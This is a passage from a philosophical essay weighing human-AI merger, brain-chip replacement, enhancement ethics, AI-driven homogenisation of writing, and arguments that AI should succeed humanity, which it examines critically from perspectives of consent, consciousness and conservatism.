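If the man's experience faded as chips replaced his neurons, at some stage he would watch a basketball game and see the players' bright red shirts as dull pink. But the chips send the same signals his neurons did, so he would still say the shirts were bright red, and seem to believe it. He would be attentive and rational, yet completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers thinks this is so implausible that the experience probably would not fade.

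John Searle imagined that such a patient would realise he was going blind as the chips went in. He would try to say so, but would hear his own voice announce that he could see a red object. Chalmers can answer that the thought "I'm going blind" would need something in the brain to produce it, and every part is still doing what it did before. The trapped minds in Egan's story could have thoughts of their own because each skull contained two working systems.

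Other critics accept that the man might be wrong about his own experience. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, a condition called Anton's syndrome. Chalmers's defenders reply that these patients' brains are malfunctioning, while the brain of the man in his thought experiment works perfectly. But the man's confident judgement comes from the same chips whose ability to support experience is in doubt, so it is poor evidence that the experience is there. Supporters of integrated information theory can accept the fading that Chalmers finds absurd. They think that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

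The argument also assumes that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does, which surgeons can't yet test since nobody has built a suitable chip. Egan's narrator doubts the assumption at sixteen, because living neurons have far more going on inside them than the jewel's switches.

Schneider proposes a "chip test" in which doctors replace a part of a patient's brain involved in consciousness with a chip, then ask her whether anything has gone missing. If she reported losing half her field of vision, that would be good evidence that the chip had failed. A report of no change would be weaker evidence that it had worked, because a chip that copied every signal would produce the same report whether or not she experienced anything. Turner and Schneider still think consciousness will be easier to test than identity, since a copy would sincerely believe it was the original.

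### Which kinds of joining are at risk

Schneider's objection applies fully to uploading and to replacing healthy brain tissue, but it does not apply to someone who asks a chatbot for a translation, a country whose tax office runs on AI, or Noland Arbaugh, whose implant replaced no part of his brain.

Devices that send signals into the brain are harder to classify. One that gives a robotic hand a sense of touch doesn't threaten anyone's survival, but one that quickly rewrote a person's memories and character could end her life on the psychological account, even if it destroyed no cells. On the same account, a person can also lose part of herself when a device is removed, as the woman who lost her seizure-warning implant believed she had.

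Turner and Schneider advise letting AI components support working brain tissue but not replace it. A chip could still take over from tissue that a stroke had already killed. They also want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements explain the dispute about identity along with the medical risks. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) says that AI companies should not decide what shape the mind takes. Turner and Schneider suggest that people who want to enhance their brains see a counsellor first, much as many American hospitals require before a genetic test.

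## What humanity might lose and whether successors could carry it on

Suppose Nadia, the caterer, sees a counsellor, has the enhancement and survives it, and nobody else can control or remove her device. She might still have lost something, and if enough people made the same choice, so might humanity. Critics of merger have described several such losses, and much of their criticism also applies to the successor view, which accepts AI as humanity's heir.

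### Dinner with slower friends

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, which would take human abilities far beyond their present limits, though he does not object to all enhancement. He relies on what he calls species-relativism, the claim that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs his reasoning in five steps.

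1. People should pursue what promotes or honours their values and avoid what does not.
2. Experiences that one species properly values may lack value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are no longer human.
4. The lives of these beings may therefore lack value for humans.
5. So people should not pursue radical enhancement.

Nadia loves long dinners with old friends. If her thinking sped up a thousandfold, a friend's two-minute story would seem to last about 33 hours. She might give up the dinners and be very happy doing something that nobody at the table could understand. Agar can accept that she would be happy, but his argument implies that Nadia now has no reason to trade the dinners for that happiness, much as she has no reason to want to become a contented dolphin.

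According to 49th Shelf's summary of *Humanity's End*, Agar thinks much longer lives could also eliminate valuable experiences. A forty-year-old who dies in an accident loses about 40 years if she would otherwise have lived to 80, but 960 if she would have lived to 1,000. Someone expecting to live to 1,000 might reasonably give up driving, mountains and the sea.

One reply is that growing up also changes what people enjoy. A six-year-old girl who loves hide-and-seek can't see the point of a four-hour dinner, but she would be mistaken to refuse to grow up. Agar can answer that the girl stays human, and he does think species boundaries matter more than cultural ones. But if Nadia's new life would be better than her old one, it is hard to see why her species should matter. *The Species-Relativist Argument* raises much the same doubt.

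The objection is stronger without the claim about species. Nadia could refuse any change that would stop her from enjoying what she loves most. This would rule out a permanent thousandfold speed-up, but not one she could turn off before dinner.

Steps 3 and 4 are only claims about what may happen, so Agar adds the precautionary principle, roughly that people should avoid even a small chance of a very bad result. The principle gives no guidance until somebody decides how bad the result must be, how much evidence is enough and what to do about it. It can also favour enhancement, because a woman who refuses a memory implant risks dementia one day stopping her from recognising her friends.

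### Equal rights and human nature

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that liberal democracies give people equal rights, despite enormous differences in strength and talent, because they all share a quality he calls "Factor X". He worries that people who became more than human might claim more than equal rights, and that infants, disabled people or anyone without enhancements might lose some of theirs. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his warning that denying humanity's special dignity "leads us down a very perilous path".

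Bostrom replies that "dignity" can mean either moral status, which is the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence and nobility of character. He thinks posthumans could have both. Fukuyama seems to assume that giving moral status to new kinds of being would take it from others. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and Bostrom sees no reason why anyone else had to lose it.

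He also doubts that humanity would split into two camps, and expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with people who have none. The tallest 90% of the population could already gang up and kill the shortest 10%, but laws and institutions prevent this even though citizens have unequal abilities.

Bostrom is right that respect is not in fixed supply. But earlier extensions of rights mostly corrected a false belief that the excluded people were inferior, whereas radical enhancement would create real and very large differences in ability. Height is also a poor comparison, because tall people still need short people as doctors, customers and spouses. Gradual disempowerment concerns what happens when that need disappears. Bostrom partly allows for this, since he would require anyone creating a being able to take over the planet to ensure first that it had humane inclinations.

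The bioethicist Leon Kass fears a loss of dignity in the second sense. He predicts that people who mastered their own nature would become contented cows, like the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that Huxley's citizens are not posthuman, since their rulers have deliberately made most of them less intelligent and less independent than ordinary people. This answers Kass's example well, although some people who chose their own enhancements might still choose contentment. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, a response to another of his essays, complains that he draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity but leaves out Kolnai's warnings against a posthuman world.

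Bostrom's most general reply is that human nature, broadly understood, has already changed along with people's tools. People now read, live in cities, fly, and survive about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. A hunter-gatherer might well regard them as posthuman, yet they have not lost their moral status or become base.

This refutes anyone who says that technology can't change human nature without destroying dignity. It is less effective against Agar. A hunter-gatherer baby from 20,000 years ago, brought up in modern Leeds, could probably learn to drive and fill in a tax return. The tools changed what people do with much the same brain, while radical enhancement would change the brain itself. The philosopher Émile Torres makes a similar distinction in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), accepting stone tools, pacemakers and cochlear implants as ways of enhancing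 "humanity as humanity" but opposing technology meant to turn people into something else. Clark would probably reply that learning arithmetic with a pencil has already changed the brain, so the distinction is one of degree.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends one conservative idea, a bias towards keeping valuable things that exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. His case doesn't rest on old things usually being better. If they were, comparing their value with that of their replacements would usually be enough to protect them.

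Suppose a town has an old theatre worth 100 on some scale of value, and a developer offers to replace it with one worth 110. Someone who wants as much value as possible will accept. Someone with Cohen's bias will accept only if

value of the new thing > value of the old thing + *b*

where *b* is the strength of the bias. If *b* is 20, the town keeps its theatre, but it would accept a replacement worth 150. The formula is a simplification of Cohen's view, but it shows that the bias need not be absolute.

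Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* sets out Cohen's three reasons. People can value a thing because of its relation to them, as Nadia values her grandmother's copper pan. They can value it as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value it contains. They can also think that some things should be accepted as given rather than treated as material to be shaped. Cohen concentrated on the second reason. He declined to say how much weight the bias should carry against other considerations, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, partly disagrees with him about that.

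Cohen's bias gives a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on humans being the best possible creatures. Even if AI successors would be wiser and happier, people would need a further reason to give up the species that already exists.

Critics can explain the examples without the bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that a thing's history can be part of its value. The old theatre might really be worth 130 because Nadia's grandparents met there, in which case even someone who wants to maximise value should keep it. Humanity has a great deal of history, so this explanation also gives some reason to preserve it. But it measures humans and successors on the same scale, so a sufficiently valuable successor would outweigh any value that history adds.

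Another reply is that the bias is only a fear of change. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this. Under the test, anyone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower human intelligence should explain why the present level happens to be best. The test challenges people who defend human limits as ideal, but Cohen never said they were. A father who wouldn't exchange his daughter for a cleverer girl needn't believe that she is exactly as clever as a child should be.

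It is still unclear what justifies the bias when no personal bond is involved. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations and prefers one he calls object-affecting. Roughly, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, while a better replacement that never comes to exist loses nothing. This makes most sense for things that can fare well or badly, so it is easier to accept for humanity, or at least for the people in it, than for a theatre.

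### Life as a gift

Cohen's third reason, that some things should be accepted as given, has a religious counterpart. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) describes scientific work as collaboration with God and does not condemn AI, but it objects to comparing people with machines by the tasks they can perform. It teaches that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and develops through illness, friendship and reconciliation, so no device that works only with data can equal it. It regards AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

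The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) applies similar teaching to merger. The commission, which advises the Vatican on doctrine, calls the transhumanist search for immortality "both naive and arrogant". It distinguishes this from posthumanism, a philosophy that dissolves the boundary between human and machine and doubts that the human form deserves to be kept. It calls posthumanism a kind of escapism based on a low opinion of human beings. The commission says both views overlook that a person's life is first a gift, which each person then has the task of shaping.

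Pope Leo XIV has since addressed AI in his own teaching letter. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the founding text of modern Catholic teaching on labour.

Bostrom's reply to Kass applies here too. Nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and people are right to refuse them. But the commission also says that people should not resign themselves to every limitation, so the two sides disagree mainly about where healing stops and redesign begins. Cochlear implants count as healing and uploading as redesign, but a drug that delayed ageing by 30 years would be hard to classify.

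The argument about embodiment is a much stronger objection to replacing people with today's AI than to hybrids. A woman with an implant still has a body and can still be ill, embrace her brother and watch the sun set.

*Antiqua et Nova* also contains a good answer to Fukuyama. It says that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, so an unconscious patient has the same dignity as anyone else. If so, nobody could lose their dignity because a neighbour became cleverer. The Vatican bases this view on the belief that God created people in his image. Those who do not share that belief need another basis for equal dignity, though many already accept that a professor has no more rights than a man with dementia.

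### Writing that grows more alike

These losses are mostly in the future, but one possible loss is already measurable. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenisation as reduced variety across different people's work, even if each piece of work improves. For example, a hundred caterers could all write better wedding menus with AI, and sixty of them could end up serving the same starter. A couple would have no reason to complain unless they had seen many of the other menus.

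In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had some people write short stories alone, while others could see one story idea from an AI or up to five. The ideas improved individual stories but made them more like one another. The similarity score averaged about 90 for unaided writers, and was 0.87 points higher for those offered one idea and 0.72 higher for those offered up to five. If a score of 100 means identical, access to one idea removed about 9 per cent of the remaining difference between stories.

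*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants, and found less variety in the contributions of people who used AI (*g* = −0.86). If scores follow a bell curve, about four in five unaided contributions differed from the others more than the typical AI-assisted contribution did. This is a large effect, but six experiments are few, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −1.33.

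In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked at meaning as well as variety. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 at random to write without AI and let the other 55 use a chatbot however they liked. Of those given the chatbot, 28 had it write little or nothing, and the rest relied on it heavily. The heavy users' essays were nearly 70 per cent more likely to stay neutral on the question, and more of these writers said the essay was not in their own voice. But the heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot, so people without strong opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

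The second part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's comments and the revisions each student then made. They gave the first drafts and the comments to three AI models and compared the results with the students' revisions. Even when told only to correct the grammar, the models changed the essays more than the students had and moved them in the same direction, while the students' revisions went in many different directions. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is close to the opposite.

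Larger collections of writing also show a loss of variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes how Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. The finding about content is more reassuring than Abdulhai and colleagues' results on meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite work reporting that researchers who use AI publish more and get more citations, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. Each researcher therefore has a reason to keep using AI.

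The effect depends a good deal on how people use AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but with ideas from AIs playing a variety of characters, and the stories did not become significantly more alike. The study had only 97 stories, compared with 293 in the original, but its margin of error of about one point either way was just small enough to make a rise in similarity as large as the original one unlikely. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who answered an AI's questions about their ideas ended up with more varied ideas than they had started with. When the AI made suggestions instead, ideas for new uses of everyday objects became less varied, but ideas for new products did not.

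So AI does not have to make people's work more alike, though it probably will when they ask an ordinary chatbot for a draft. Most of the experiments leave a person in charge of the writing, but *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that AI can now carry out most of the process, with a person contributing at only one stage. If that becomes normal, the experiments may understate the loss of variety, and future models will learn from less varied writing.

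### The case for mind children

Inheritance is central to the successor view. In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that genes stopped being humanity's only inheritance long ago. Children also receive language, mathematics and the contents of libraries, and this second inheritance has grown enormously while genes have hardly changed. He expected machines to carry all of it on without a human body. People would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like ageing parents, "silently fade away". Moravec did not consider this a catastrophe, because the machines would be able to remember nearly everything about their makers and would have a reason to do so. In his later book *Robot* (1999), he hoped that people could arrange a comfortable retirement first.

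The economist Robin Hanson asks why anyone would find this future worse than an ordinary one. In essays from 2023, including *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he treats advanced AIs as our descendants and fear of them as largely a bias against descendants who are different. Values have changed so much over the past thousand years that a medieval farmer would find much of modern life shocking, and they will probably change far more if biological humans continue for another ten thousand. Strangeness alone therefore can't explain why someone would accept biological descendants but fear equally strange AI ones.

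Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable. He gave the argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

1. No single authority speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
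4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to augmented humans. He thinks people can choose to see these new beings as strangers and be alarmed, or as offspring and be proud of having started something that matters in the history of the universe. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly made the similar claim that digital life is a desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

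The strongest version of the successor view combines these points. Everyone now alive will die anyway. Most people hope that love, curiosity, knowledge and beauty will outlast them, and none of these obviously needs to be biological. If AI could carry them further than humans can, perhaps to planets where no human could breathe, insisting on human descendants would limit their reach, much as a composer would limit the reach of their music by letting only family play it.

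Sutton's four steps show at most that succession will happen, though, not that it will be good. The fourth step is also doubtful among humans, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. It is more convincing for whole species, because human intelligence is a large part of why chimpanzees depend on people to survive.

### Consciousness, consent and taking sides

The successors might feel nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society with astonishing technology and nobody there to enjoy it, which he called a "Disneyland without children". If AIs have no experiences, no love or curiosity would outlast us, only behaviour that resembled them. Doubts about whether chips can support experience are more serious here than for a single patient, because after succession there might be nobody left to notice that we had been wrong.

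An enthusiast could accept the risk on the basis of expected value, but the same reasoning favours waiting. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an AI future is worth 1,000 if the AIs are conscious and nothing if they are not. Even with a one in ten chance of consciousness, the AI future has an expected value of 100. But if civilisation could last a billion years, spending a thousand of them finding out whether machines can be conscious would take a millionth of that time, and could prevent the loss of everything. Sutton's first step is not an argument against waiting, because it only gives a reason to think that people won't wait.

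Living people have also not agreed to be replaced. Torres describes an argument that replacing humans with AI would be no stranger than a new human generation arriving every thirty years or so, which nobody minds. But a new generation does not normally shorten its parents' lives or prevent their neighbours from having children. Parents also usually choose to have children, whereas a few companies are building AI on behalf of eight billion people without asking them.

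Giving everyone a veto would be too strict, since one person could then have stopped the printing press. A more reasonable minimum is that nobody should die early, lose their livelihood or be unable to raise a family because of a successor they did not want. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, which seems hard to reconcile with Sutton's belief that it is inevitable. Truthdig calls the view that posthumans should replace humanity "pro-extinctionism". Someone could think AIs worthy of inheriting the world and still reject that view, just as a father can admire his children without wanting to die to make their lives easier.

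Hanson's charge of partiality is harder to answer by pointing to some special human quality, since an AI might have that quality too. The philosopher Bernard Williams relied on no such quality in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought that people can care especially about humans without believing that humans matter most to the universe. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If some humans agreed and offered to help, Williams thought the right question to ask them would be whose side they were on.

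Racists also appeal to loyalty to their own group, so loyalty alone can't settle what people may do to others. It seems to justify some acts better than others. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger's child to get her own a place at school. Similarly, partiality towards humans is a decent reason not to create a successor, but a much weaker reason to destroy conscious AIs that already exist. Cohen's bias towards existing value would by then protect those AIs as well.

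Hanson can ask what exactly people are loyal to. Many would name particular people, the children those people have or hope to have, and the places they live in, rather than human culture or DNA. DNA does seem an odd thing to be loyal to, and AIs trained on human writing do carry a good deal of human culture. But a successor that carried on the culture would still not replace those people and places.

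### Where a gradual merger could end

Suppose Nadia uses an AI assistant and keeps her own brain. Her daughter gets an implant at 30, and her granddaughter grows up with one and stores most of her memories in it. Two generations later, a member of the family decides to have no biological parts, and her child never has any. Each of them loves her parents and makes her own choice, and none of them thinks humanity is ending. If every family did the same, there would be no biological humans left, which is also how Moravec's story ends.

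The change might take less than five generations. Suppose a hybrid's thinking is half biological today, the biological half stays the same, and the machine half doubles every two years. After *t* years the biological share is

1 / (1 + 2^(*t*/2))

The biological share of computation is about 3 per cent after ten years and 0.1 per cent after twenty. Kurzweil expects something similar. The biological part might still control the whole by choosing all its goals, but someone would eventually question whether that part was worth keeping alive.

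Merging with AI could produce much the same world as being replaced by it, even though supporters offer merger as a way for humans to avoid replacement. Sutton expects power to pass to AI or to augmented humans, so his conclusion covers both. Anyone who argues that merger is better because it is gradual has to point to differences in what happens along the way.

One difference is that people could reverse a slow merger. If Nadia's granddaughter finds that the implant has dulled her pleasure in music, she can have it removed, and her children can decide against one. If machines replaced everyone at once, nobody would be left to change course. A slow merger also gives people time to investigate whether the electronic parts support conscious experience, though this helps only if they stop when the evidence suggests that the parts don't.

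The clearest difference would be what happens to people who refuse to merge with AI. In one version of the future, a farming family without implants can still own its land, vote, see a doctor and raise children, and biological humans disappear only if every such family eventually chooses otherwise. In another, taxes and competition force the family to merge or sell its land. The two versions could look identical after 300 years, but only the first would answer the objection from consent.

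It would not satisfy everyone. Hanson would regret little in either version as long as the descendants flourished. Agar would think that both had given up experiences humans had reason to value. Someone with Cohen's bias would count the end of biological humanity as a loss even if every family had chosen it freely, just as a language with a thousand years of poems can disappear because each couple, for good reasons, raises its children in another.
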